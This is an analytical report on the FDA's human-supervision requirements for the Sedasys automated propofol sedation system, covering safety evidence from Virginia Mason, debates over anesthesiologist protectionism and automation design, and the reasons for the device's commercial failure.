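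Sedasys received easier terms than either drug, since the FDA accepted backup on site instead of requiring the operator to have anesthesia training. The agency's reviewers saw a downside to keeping Sedasys off the market, because patients would have been left with the older sedatives, which had worse oxygen results in the trial. Investigators recorded low oxygen as a possibly drug-related adverse event in 27 patients on the older sedatives but in only one on Sedasys, and one of the control patients needed ventilation by mask.

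Unrestricted approval would have been too permissive, because nobody had tested the training program in practice. The FDA wrote that its evaluation "can only be completed by review of clinical data", so the anesthesia professional on site was there to protect patients while hospitals collected that data. The reviewers also thought that makers of later sedation machines could use the same training program, and that the approval might encourage companies to develop feedback control for other drugs.

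### The protectionism view

Gastroenterologists who hold this view start from their own experience with propofol. Many of them, mostly outside the United States, had given the drug for years with a trained nurse and no anesthesia professional. Four American gastroenterology and liver societies endorsed the practice in a joint *Position statement* (Vargo, Cohen and colleagues, 2009). According to Becker's ASC Review, the societies required the team to have "training specific to the administration of propofol".

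Their main evidence is a worldwide count of 646,080 cases in which endoscopists directed the use of propofol. Rex, Deenadayalu and colleagues (2009), in *Endoscopist-directed administration of propofol*, reviewed all the published work and contacted every endoscopist they knew of who gave the drug this way.

| Outcome | Number | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 of 646,080 | 1 in 162,000 |
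| Permanent neurologic injury | 0 of 646,080 | none |
| Breathing tube inserted | 11 of 646,080 | 1 in 59,000 |
| Mask ventilation, all cases with data | 489 of 569,220 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Mask ventilation, upper endoscopy | 185 of 185,245 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mask ventilation, colonoscopy | 20 of 142,863 | 1 in 7,100 |

Two of the patients who died had pancreatic cancer, one had severe heart-muscle disease and one was severely disabled. Probably none of them would have met the health criteria for Sedasys. Rex and colleagues report a death rate lower than in published data on endoscopists using the older sedatives, and comparable to that for general anesthesia given by anesthesiologists.

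These figures also bear on the rescue argument. Hundreds of patients needed help with breathing, and nearly all survived without lasting brain injury. If the teams treating them mostly had no anesthesia professional, as the practice implies, then people without that background can learn to rescue patients from propofol.

The count has weaknesses. About two-thirds of the cases were unpublished, and the information on them came from doctors who had chosen to use the method. The comparison death rates came from other studies with different patients. But doctors are unlikely to forget a death or an emergency breathing tube, so the low totals for those events are more trustworthy than a count of brief oxygen drops would be.

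Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a review, cites a series of more than 36,000 endoscopies in which nurses gave propofol. Fewer than 0.2% of patients had a significant event such as a pause in breathing that required assisted ventilation, and none died or suffered permanent injury. Some of these cases may also be in the worldwide count. In Germany, a guideline has allowed nurses to give propofol since 2008, and *Safety analysis of endoscopist-directed propofol sedation* (2014) drew on 24,441 patients from 53 ordinary outpatient practices.

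Two anesthesiologists at the University of Florida reviewed the literature and concluded that a routine colonoscopy does not always require an anesthesiologist, according to UF Health's *Is an anesthesiologist needed for routine colonoscopies?* Professional guidelines remain divided. *Sedation practices for routine gastrointestinal endoscopy*, a systematic review, found three documents recommending that nurses not give propofol.

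If specialists add little safety, their cost is hard to justify. Rex and colleagues estimated that using anesthesia specialists in all their cases would have cost $5.3 million for each year of life saved, even on the generous assumption that the specialists prevented all four deaths. The figure is so high because nearly all the patients would have been fine without a specialist. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist adds $400 to each procedure. The bill for 646,080 procedures is then about $258 million, or $65 million per death prevented. In *Update on Endoscopist-Administered Propofol Sedation for Endoscopic Procedures*, an interview he gave while waiting for the FDA to reconsider Sedasys, Vargo compares the $5.3 million estimate with the $50,000 to $100,000 that health economists commonly treat as good value.

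The cost may also harm health. Friedrich and colleagues, who studied 10,000 propofol cases at a German practice, argue that paying for anesthesia threatens screening programs for colorectal cancer. If fewer people are screened as a result, a rule meant to prevent rare sedation deaths could increase cancer deaths.

Anesthesia professionals had a lot of income at stake. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that their share of American outpatient colonoscopies rose from 16.7% to 58.1% between 2006 and 2015, and describes the cost as considerable and the effect on quality indicators as minimal. An anesthesiologist added at least $600 to the price of a colonoscopy, compared with about $150 for Sedasys, according to *Anesthesiologists Battle Cost-Saving Colonoscopy Sedation Device* in Becker's ASC Review. Jean-Marc Dumonceau, the lead author of a European guideline on giving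 propofol without anesthesiologists, made the accusation in the title of a 2012 editorial, *Nonanesthesiologist administration of propofol: it's all about money*. Lin, another gastroenterologist, whose team used Sedasys in Seattle, shares this view.

The same critics distrust how the FDA reached its position. Only three witnesses testified when an FDA advisory committee considered the propofol petition in November 2005, and all three were anesthesiologists who wanted to keep the warning. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005) records that one of them ran Somnia, a company that sells anesthesia services to surgical centers. Vargo complains that the FDA's eventual refusal cited none of the extensive safety data. The agency wrote that it had considered the literature the petitioners supplied, but the worldwide count appeared four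 years after they filed.

For Sedasys, the critics mainly object to the backup requirement. A clinic would buy the machine largely to avoid paying for an anesthesia professional, but the FDA required the clinic to have one on site anyway. The nurse anesthetists, who opposed the machine, called the requirement vague and said it "generally limits the machine's utility and cost-effectiveness". The limit to simple procedures in healthy patients also suited the profession. PublicSource's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* quotes Johnson & Johnson's general manager for Sedasys calling the narrow indication "comforting to anesthesiologists". *Case study*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, later listed the ASA's opposition and the small number of permitted procedures as root causes of the product's failure.

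People who profit from a safety rule can still be right about the danger, so none of this refutes the rescue argument. Both sides also had financial interests. Vargo, a co-author of the published report on the Sedasys trial, acknowledges that some gastroenterology practices employ their own anesthesiologists and keep the revenue, which gave those practices a reason to prefer the expensive arrangement. In *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, Egan, an anesthesiologist who had received consulting fees from Ethicon, describes the wider dispute over propofol as a mixture of politics, regulation, payment, staffing and real concern about training.

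### The design view

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever can't be automated. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

Watching is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Taking over is hard because unused skills fade and the operator has lost track of the process, two problems the FDA's guidance also lists. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than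 average. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

With Sedasys, the anesthesia professional kept in practice by treating other patients, while the nurse who was watching rarely had to rescue anyone.

Bainbridge wanted to keep operators and give them regular time at the manual controls or in a simulator. She also recommended machines that fail in an obvious way. If a failure would develop too fast for a person to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

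In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when such an arrangement fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators and reporters blamed the operators, who had been misled by a control room light about a valve that was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them few chances to practice.

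A supervision condition can put a nurse in the same position. The label makes the nurse responsible for monitoring the patient, so after an injury the hospital, the maker and the regulator can all ask why the nurse did not act. They may then pay less attention to a confusing display or a badly chosen alarm threshold.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, extends the criticism to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used in public decisions, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, while others require that an official be able to override the software or contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, because they often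 accept bad advice and override good advice. The rules can therefore do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable and shifting responsibility from the agency that bought it to the employee who uses it.

Green's remedy would require an agency, before the public reviews its plan, to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The FDA's 2023 guidance takes a similar approach to risks that a device's label leaves to the user.

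In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain why regulators keep writing such rules. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators add a person who is strong where the machine is weak and expect to get the best of both, but the combination creates new problems, including poor handovers and misplaced trust. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system so that the person can serve that purpose. A person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, bear legal responsibility, treat people with dignity, or keep a job, and each purpose needs a different design. On Sedasys, the nurse was mainly there to correct errors and the anesthesia professional was there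 for emergencies, so evidence that one was effective would not show that the other was.

Together, these arguments favor controls that work even when the supervisor is distracted. Sedasys had several, including its dose caps and its inability to deepen sedation on its own. Limits on patients and procedures reduce the number of emergencies, and liability gives the maker a financial reason to build a safer machine. But liability is a weak control for devices like Sedasys in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. A regulator that wanted to rely on liability would probably need Congress to change the law.

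Defenders of human supervision reply that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which the overseer cannot check at the time. A nurse, by contrast, can see whether a patient's chest is moving. Defenders also argue that accident studies are a biased sample, because a crash leads to an investigation, while a nurse who repositions a patient's head and restores normal breathing may leave only a line in a chart. They add that limits built into a machine cover only the failures its designers foresaw, while a person may be able to handle an unforeseen one.

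Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but does not reject human oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail, much as democracies limit and check their officials. The four requirements of Sterz and colleagues support a similar reply. If a supervisor fails for lack of training, information or working controls, a regulator can try to supply what is missing before concluding that supervision does not work.

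### Where the views part

The three views disagree most directly about what the required humans did when something went wrong. If the safeguard view is right, there should be cases in which the machine and the first supervisor missed a problem and someone else caught it. Gastroenterologists who see the conditions as protectionism expect few such cases, because they think a trained team can deal with nearly all emergencies itself. If the design view is right, we would expect late or missed responses, followed by blame for the staff. A low number of rescues could mean either that the backup was unnecessary or that nobody called for help when they should have, so the useful evidence is what supervisors did when a failure occurred.

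The parties also explain the machine's commercial failure differently. If the conditions were responsible, clinics should have turned Sedasys down because they still had to pay for anesthesia cover, and hospitals that already had anesthesia staff on site should have been more willing to buy it. Those who see the conditions as safeguards can accept that they hurt sales, since a regulator may reasonably decide that a product is not worth selling without its safeguards. But if hospitals with anesthesia staff did not want the machine either, the protectionism account is much weaker.

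Whether regulators can ease supervision conditions matters most to the safeguard view. The FDA meant the Sedasys backup requirement to be temporary. If regulators never relax such requirements, protection that was meant to be temporary becomes permanent, and the professions that benefit from it have little reason to help with the studies. Devices that stayed on the market longer than Sedasys can show whether regulators relax these requirements.

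Supporters of the design view think limiting a device to a narrow enough use can replace a supervisor. The rescue argument suggests this will not work for sedation, because even a healthy patient having a simple procedure can slip into general anesthesia. Limiting the use may work for a device that makes one well-defined decision and does little harm when it does not act.

The views also lead to different advice on AI agents. Someone persuaded by the safeguard view might require approval prompts for many actions at first and remove them as the agent builds a good record. The protectionism view gives a reason to check whether the people demanding human approval are paid to provide it. The design view implies that restricting which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach would be better, because a prompt protects nobody if a tired person clicks through it. How much of this advice is sound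 depends partly on whether agents' failures have known warning signs and remedies, as a sedated patient's slowing breath does.

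## Whether the required humans caught what the machine missed

The FDA required Sedasys to be used with a trained team member watching the patient and an anesthesia professional on site. The evidence on the team member is fairly encouraging, though most of it comes from one hospital. There is very little evidence on the anesthesia professional. In a year of routine colonoscopies at that hospital, a team called for an anesthesiologist once, and the patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to act.

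### What the machine left to people

Sedasys could cut the propofol, but it could not lift a patient's chin to open the airway. Excessively deep sedation was a harder problem because a patient can be unconscious and still breathe normally. According to the FDA, the machine paused or stopped the drug only for oxygen or breathing problems, so an unresponsive patient who was breathing well kept receiving it. Lin and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, in which the machine could also reduce or stop the infusion if the patient was severely unresponsive.

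In the approval trial, one colonoscopy patient on Sedasys spent 16 minutes over-sedated, in deep sedation or general anesthesia, which is hard to reconcile with the label's description of such episodes as "non-sustained". The longest time in the control group was 22 minutes, so the problem was not unique to the machine. The FDA's figures do not show whether the nurse missed the change or noticed it and judged the patient safe.

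Ethicon's two early studies came closest to comparing supervisors, because anesthesiologists ran the machine for half of the patients and gastroenterology teams ran it for the rest. The mean oxygen-desaturation score was 6 for the anesthesiologists' patients and 12 for the teams' patients, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.54). With groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected, and the teams had an expert beside them.

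### A year at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason, the Seattle hospital that adopted Sedasys in September 2014, had the only American endoscopy unit to use it on a large scale. Its 17 gastroenterologists performed 2,677 colonoscopies with the machine in the first year. A specially trained nurse ran it on the gastroenterologist's spoken orders, while a technician helped with the procedure. *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2019) covers 926 upper endoscopies from the same year.

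| Event | Colonoscopy (2,677) | Upper endoscopy (926) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fall in oxygen, below 90% | 20 (0.7%) | 11 (1.2%) |
| Low blood pressure without symptoms | 21 (0.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Marked agitation or discomfort from too little sedation | 4 (0.1%) | 15 (1.6%) |
| Sharper fall in oxygen, with mask ventilation for under a minute | 2 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) |

The 20 mild falls in oxygen during colonoscopy were treated by lifting the patient's chin and reducing or pausing the propofol. The machine could change the dose by itself, but a person had to lift the chin. The 21 cases of low blood pressure depended on people even more, because the remedy was to lower the propofol rate, and Sedasys was designed to leave that decision to the clinician.

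Two colonoscopy patients needed someone to push air into their lungs through a face mask (mask ventilation). In one case the gastroenterologist called for an anesthesiologist, who did not intervene because the patient recovered quickly. The only death came 14 days after a colonoscopy that revealed a severely damaged bowel, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to the bowel disease.

Mask ventilation was used in about 1 in 150 upper endoscopies and 1 in 1,340 colonoscopies, a roughly ninefold difference that is too large to attribute to chance. Upper endoscopy was also the procedure in which Sedasys had missed its main endpoint in the approval trial. Each rate was five to seven times the corresponding rate in Rex and colleagues' worldwide count. The comparison is rough, because the hospital was learning a new method and the worldwide count may have missed some cases, but it provides no evidence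 that the machine made such emergencies rarer.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the machine is safe for low-risk patients. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had consulted for the manufacturer. The unit sent sicker patients elsewhere and excluded anyone with chronic obstructive lung disease or heart failure. The comparison group had received the older sedatives a year earlier, and the hospital could not retrieve their complication data, so the paper compares recovery times but not safety. An earlier study of the first three months had complication data for both methods and found similar rates, but it included only 244 Sedasys patients.

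The paper's methods section counts mask ventilation and an emergency call for anesthesia staff as serious events. By that definition there were two serious sedation-related events, so the paper's statement that there were none also needs correcting.

A bigger problem is that the hospital's count may include only the events that staff noticed and wrote down. In the approval trial, 5% of Sedasys colonoscopy patients had an oxygen level below 90% for more than 15 seconds. At that rate, Virginia Mason would have had about 135 such patients, but it reported 22. Better technique or more oxygen might explain some of the difference, but staff in a busy unit probably don't record every brief dip that corrects itself. The count is therefore stronger evidence that staff could treat the problems they noticed than that they noticed every problem.

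The paper gives no figures for how deeply patients were sedated, although this was the FDA's main worry. If the trial's rates held, about 65 of the 2,677 patients were sedated more deeply than intended, and about 27 of those reached general anesthesia. The true numbers could have been higher, because the average propofol dose at Virginia Mason was 251 milligrams, compared with 105 milligrams in the trial. The dose was higher partly because doctors gradually stopped giving an opioid first and used more propofol instead. About 1.4% of patients were also in a sicker category than the approval covered. The hospital was open about this off-label use, but within a year its routine practice had moved away from what the trial tested.

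### What zero rescues can show

No anesthesia professional had to rescue a colonoscopy patient by hand. Zero events in 2,677 patients still leaves room for a real risk. The highest rate p that is compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no rescues 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁶⁷⁷ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0011

The true rate could therefore be as high as 1.1 rescues per 1,000 patients. The FDA wanted 99% confidence that it was no higher than 1 per 1,000. The confidence that Virginia Mason's colonoscopies provide is

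1 − 0.999²⁶⁷⁷ ≈ 0.93

or 93%. That is respectable for one hospital's first year, but it falls short of the FDA's test. Even a passing result would have applied mainly to Virginia Mason, whose gastroenterologists were all experienced and certified in advanced life support. A clinic with less practiced staff might have had a different rate.

Across upper endoscopies and colonoscopies, 8 of 3,603 patients needed mask ventilation. At that rate, about 16 of the 7,430 patients in the FDA's planned rescue study would have needed it. The study allowed at most one rescue by an anesthesia professional, so gastroenterology teams would have had to manage nearly all of these cases. Virginia Mason's two colonoscopy cases suggest that a good team can do this, but two cases are too few to establish how reliably.

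### The studies that ended early

The alarm-response study would have measured how often a team failed to respond, which the Virginia Mason figures leave out. Its 51 patients all came from a single site, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The FDA's database gives no findings for this study or for the rescue study, which also ended early.

Data from 51 patients could not have shown much about how often the team missed alarms anyway. At the approval trial's rates, three to six of them would have had an oxygen level below 90%. The yellow alarm came earlier, at 92%, so there would have been somewhat more alarms than that. If the team had answered all of a hypothetical ten alarms, the true rate of missed alarms could still have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

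The study also excluded people with sleep apnea or a body mass index of 35 or more, whose airways are more likely to become blocked under sedation. The label had no weight limit, and Virginia Mason accepted patients with an index of up to 40. So even a perfect result would have provided little evidence about the heavier patients whom hospitals were already sedating.

In one year Virginia Mason sedated four times as many people as the alarm study needed and almost half as many as the rescue study needed. If the FDA had made recording alarms and responses a condition of using the machine, instead of relying on separate studies with their own enrollment, that one hospital could have supplied much of the missing evidence. Sedasys was already measuring oxygen and breathing and adjusting the drug, so it could presumably have logged most of this automatically, though someone would still have had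 to record the chin lifts.

### The same hospital without the machine

Virginia Mason stopped using Sedasys in late 2016 and switched to the programmable infusion pumps that hospitals already own. A nurse controlled the pump under the gastroenterologist's direction and followed the same dosing limits and safety protocol. These pumps do not slow the drug when a patient's oxygen falls, so the nurse now had to do it. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared the first eight months of this approach with the hospital's earlier methods.

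| Method | Patients | Mask ventilations | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older sedatives (midazolam and fentanyl) | 3,809 | 3 | 1 in 1,270 |
| Sedasys | 3,603 | 8 | 1 in 450 |
| Nurse with an ordinary pump | 3,331 | 4 | 1 in 830 |

Mask ventilation did not become more common after the hospital gave up the machine's automatic pauses, which suggests that the pauses had not been preventing many emergencies. The most likely explanation is that most of the safety came from an attentive nurse, the dose limits and the choice of healthy patients.

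None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, however. The numbers are small, and the true rate with the pump could still be about twice the rate with Sedasys. The staff also had two years' more experience with propofol by then, and their skill may have come partly from using the machine. The figure for the older sedatives needs particular caution because the hospital had earlier been unable to retrieve complication data for patients who received them.

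### Doctors checking automated doses

Simulation lets researchers test supervisors on failures that are too rare or too dangerous to study in patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor and an actor playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The doctors could revise their own doses, and they had to say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

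The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two that were dangerously high or low. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations but asked for a senior colleague's opinion in roughly half of those cases. The paper's abstract reports that doctors "rejected" 92% of unsafe recommendations, a figure that includes these requests for help. Counting these requests as rejections assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error.

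This is good evidence for human supervision. Most doctors did not just accept the machine's recommendations, and they changed their dose only 5% of the time when the actor playing the nurse made scripted objections. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, so a few of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements.

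Suppose a real system made 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. Doctors who behaved as they did in the experiment would stop about 8 of those 10, but they would also stop 29% of the 990 safe ones, or about 287. Stopping a safe dose need not harm the patient, since the doctor's own dose may be just as good. But a hospital would gain little from automating a task if its doctors overruled the machine that often, and it might respond by making the machine harder to overrule.

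The conditions also made errors easier for the doctors to catch. They had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. They had also worked out their own dose to compare with the AI's before seeing it. A nurse beside a closed-loop device usually has no independent answer to compare with the device's, and may go months without seeing a serious fault.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest that they recognized the number was wrong without investigating further. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but did not look back at the patient's monitor or chart any more than usual. This approach works for a wildly excessive dose, but it might not work for a moderate error that is dangerous only because of something in the patient's chart.

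### Monitors, alarms and attention

Better information can help a bedside supervisor act sooner. *The effect of capnography on the incidence of hypoxia during sedation* describes a randomized trial of mildly obese patients having endoscopies. Researchers used a capnometer to monitor the breathing of 112 patients and gave 113 others standard monitoring. Severe low oxygen occurred in 5.4% of the capnometer group and 14.2% of the standard group (p = 0.026).

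Patients benefited because staff acted on the readings. Staff intervened in 86% of the patients with a capnometer, compared with 30% of the others. In 93 of the 96 capnometer patients who needed help, staff only had to raise the oxygen flow or lift the chin or jaw. Every patient in the capnometer group who developed low oxygen had first shown abnormal breathing or stopped breathing, so the warning came before the harm. Staff intervened in about six extra patients for each case of severe low oxygen they prevented, which seems worthwhile when the intervention is as minor as a chin lift.

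Vargo led a randomized trial in healthier patients, who were well or mildly ill and having routine endoscopies under moderate sedation. Capnography did not change how often they had low oxygen, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Capnography Fails to Improve Hypoxemia Detection in Routine GI Procedures*. The two results could both be right if extra monitoring helps mainly when patients are likely to have trouble breathing. Sedasys was approved for people more like Vargo's patients, but it gave them propofol, which can deepen sedation quickly.

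Staff also have to believe that the monitor matters. *A focused ethnography of how endoscopy practitioners utilize capnography in sedated patients* found that anesthesia staff relied on capnography to keep patients breathing adequately, while nurses treated it as secondary to watching the patient. The nurses' habit is partly reasonable, because a capnometer can give false readings when a patient breathes through the mouth or the sampling tube moves. But treating capnography as secondary is risky with a machine that raises the oxygen flow automatically. Extra oxygen can keep the blood oxygen level normal for a while after breathing has weakened, so a nurse who relies on that reading may notice the problem late.

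More monitoring also means more alarms, and staff who hear many alarms that need no action may begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In the approval trial, 127 of the 358 colonoscopy patients on Sedasys stopped breathing for more than 30 seconds at least once, but only 18 had low oxygen. An alarm for every such pause would have sounded in about a third of procedures, and at least six in seven of the patients who triggered it would have had acceptable oxygen levels throughout.

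Some of those alarms would have been real. The machine stopped the propofol when it detected a pause, which may be why the patient's oxygen never fell. To the nurse, though, such an alarm looks much like a false one, because the patient is fine a minute later in both cases. Someone supervising a machine that corrects most problems by itself can therefore learn that alarms do not need a response.

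Unwanted signals may have been a practical problem with Sedasys. In February 2016 the FDA approved software changes to how the machine handled disturbances in the oxygen reading and a "redundant" message about signal quality, according to a copy of the agency's record titled *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*. Another change let staff switch from the handset to manual checks of responsiveness during a procedure. These changes are consistent with complaints about nuisance signals, but they don't show whether any nurse ignored a real alarm, which the canceled alarm-response study was designed to find out.

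### What the standby professional added

Serious emergencies are so rare in these procedures that the value of having an anesthesia professional on standby is hard to measure. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* cites a registry of 368,206 endoscopies in which 0.01% of sedated patients had a major complication. At that rate, Virginia Mason would have seen one such complication about every three years. A hospital would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to learn whether the standby improved the outcome.

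Results suggest that teams without an anesthesiologist can handle the common problems. *Impact of Non‐Anesthesiologist‐Administered Propofol Sedation for Outpatient Endoscopy in the Healthcare System* reports 2,491 colonoscopies in which 44 patients had an adverse event, most often low oxygen. The endoscopist managed every event, and none of these patients had a severe outcome.

The same study's comparison of similar patients is less reassuring. After matching, 9 of 256 patients sedated without an anesthesiologist had an adverse event, compared with 1 of 174 patients sedated by an anesthesiologist. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.249), but the groups were too small to rule out a real advantage for anesthesiologists. Anesthesiologists had the lower rate even though they gave three times as much propofol and so were probably managing deeper sedation.

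Both mask ventilations during colonoscopy at Virginia Mason lasted less than a minute, probably less time than a standby professional elsewhere in the building would need to hear the call, arrive and take over. In an emergency of that kind, the patient depends on the people already in the room. A standby could matter more if the team cannot get air in with a mask, or if the patient does not recover and needs a breathing tube. Neither happened in Virginia Mason's published cases.

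Festor and colleagues' experiment suggests another limit, that a second person helps only when the first one asks. Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. Confident staff may be right to ask less often, but a confident nurse or gastroenterologist who misjudges a patient may not call for help.

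The case for a trained person at the bedside with no other duties is therefore much stronger than the case for a standby. Staff at Virginia Mason treated dozens of problems that the machine could not resolve alone, and the capnography trial shows that prompt, simple actions can prevent severe low oxygen in patients at higher risk. The standby remains a reasonable precaution against a rare disaster, but no study has shown how often it helped. The FDA's planned count of rescues would have left out Virginia Mason's one call because the anesthesiologist did not intervene. A record of such calls would have shown whether help could arrive in time.

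## Whether the conditions caused Sedasys to fail commercially

The FDA's conditions made Sedasys harder to sell, especially to clinics with no anesthesia professional on site, but they probably were not the only reason it failed. Hospitals that already had anesthesia staff could meet the backup requirement at little cost, yet very few adopted the machine. How American insurers pay for sedation seems to have mattered at least as much.

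### From launch to withdrawal

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics dates the commercial launch of Sedasys to October 13, 2014, a few weeks after Virginia Mason began using the machine. Seven months later, only four American hospitals had it, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). In March 2016, 17 months after the launch, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling the machine.

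Ethicon did not publicly blame the FDA. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes a spokesperson who said the company was leaving the business to "further prioritize our investments in high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities". Its parent, Johnson & Johnson, was restructuring its medical device division at the time and planned to cut about 3,000 jobs. BioWorld's *Rough start to 2016* puts the expected savings at nearly $1 billion a year and reports that the division's sales fell 2.9% in the first nine months of 2015.

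The restructuring explains the timing better than the choice of product, since a company looking for savings usually keeps what sells. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributed the withdrawal to poor sales, and Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* reported the same explanation from a company insider. At Johnson & Johnson's price of $150 to $200 per use, Virginia Mason's 3,603 patients would have brought in roughly $540,000 to $720,000 in the first year, and four hospitals of that size less than $3 million. By comparison, the device division sold $6.36 billion worth of products in the second quarter of 2015 alone.

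Ethicon may have decided quite late to stop selling Sedasys. In December 2015 it asked the FDA to approve another design change, and the FDA approved it on March 15, 2016, according to a copy of the agency's record titled *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*.

The count of four hospitals is also an imperfect measure of demand, because the slow start was partly intentional. Johnson & Johnson was deliberately cautious in limiting the launch, according to the Americus Times-Recorder. But Gapinski reports that the company was still slow to find new users after the first few.

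### The May 2015 recall

Ethicon began a recall of Sedasys on May 13, 2015. The FDA put the recall in Class I, the most serious category, meaning the defect has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

Some users had disinfected the control unit by methods that were not in the instructions, and this had degraded its plastic, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of the FDA's data kept by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The cause was unrelated to how the machine dosed propofol. Ethicon wrote to customers asking them to post the notice and to call if they were worried about the condition of their machines. In July the FDA approved a warning in the manual against disinfectants based on quaternary ammonium compounds, according to *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*.

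The recall covered 14 units in four states (Ohio, Rhode Island, Texas and Washington). That fits the count of four hospitals, so these may have been most of the machines then in use. A Class I recall could have put off some buyers, but it is unlikely to have been a major cause of the failure, because sales were already slow and Ethicon had a simple remedy.

### What the machine could save

Press reports often compared the $150 to $200 fee with anesthesia charges of $2,000, the top of the $600 to $2,000 range that Robohub's *Sedasys, a robotic anesthesiologist* (2013) gives for an anesthesiologist. Even $600 may be well above what insurers typically paid.

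National totals allow a check. The Americus Times-Recorder reports that Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year and that anesthesia services for colonoscopy cost an estimated $1.1 billion in 2009. In that year a little over 30% of colonoscopy patients received such services, according to figures from the RAND Corporation that HealthLeaders cites. The average cost per patient was then roughly

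$1.1 billion ÷ (14 million × 0.30) ≈ $260

The inputs come from different sources, and the spending estimate may leave out some payers. But even if anesthesia professionals had sedated only half as many patients, the average would have been about $520. One anesthesiologist, commenting on The Health Care Blog's *An Anesthesiologist Thinks Out Loud* (2013), wrote that the practice's main commercial insurer paid a set fee of about $200 for a colonoscopy. That is one person's remark, but the figure is close to the calculated average.

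At $260, Sedasys would have saved $60 to $110 per procedure even if the FDA had required no backup at all.

The effect of the backup requirement depended on how busy the clinic was and whether it already had an anesthesia professional. Suppose an anesthesiologist earns $277,000 a year, the median salary reported in the Americus Times-Recorder, and works 230 days. That is about $1,200 a day, before benefits and insurance. Toledo Hospital, one of the four hospitals that used Sedasys, did about 15 procedures a day in each colonoscopy suite. The table compares a room that busy with one that does five a day, and assumes a Sedasys fee of $175.

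| Cost of sedation per procedure | 5 procedures a day | 15 procedures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Employed anesthesiologist, no machine | $240 | $80 |
| Sedasys, if the FDA had required no backup | $175 | $175 |
| Sedasys, anesthesia professional already on site for other work | $175 | $175 |
| Sedasys, anesthesiologist hired only as backup | $415 | $255 |

The backup requirement hurt Sedasys most in quiet clinics with no anesthesia staff. Without the requirement, the machine would have saved such a clinic $65 per procedure, but with it, the machine cost $175 more than an anesthesiologist working alone. A clinic that had to hire an anesthesiologist anyway would have had no reason to rent the machine. The FDA set no limit on how many rooms could share one backup, but this would not have helped a clinic too small to have several rooms.

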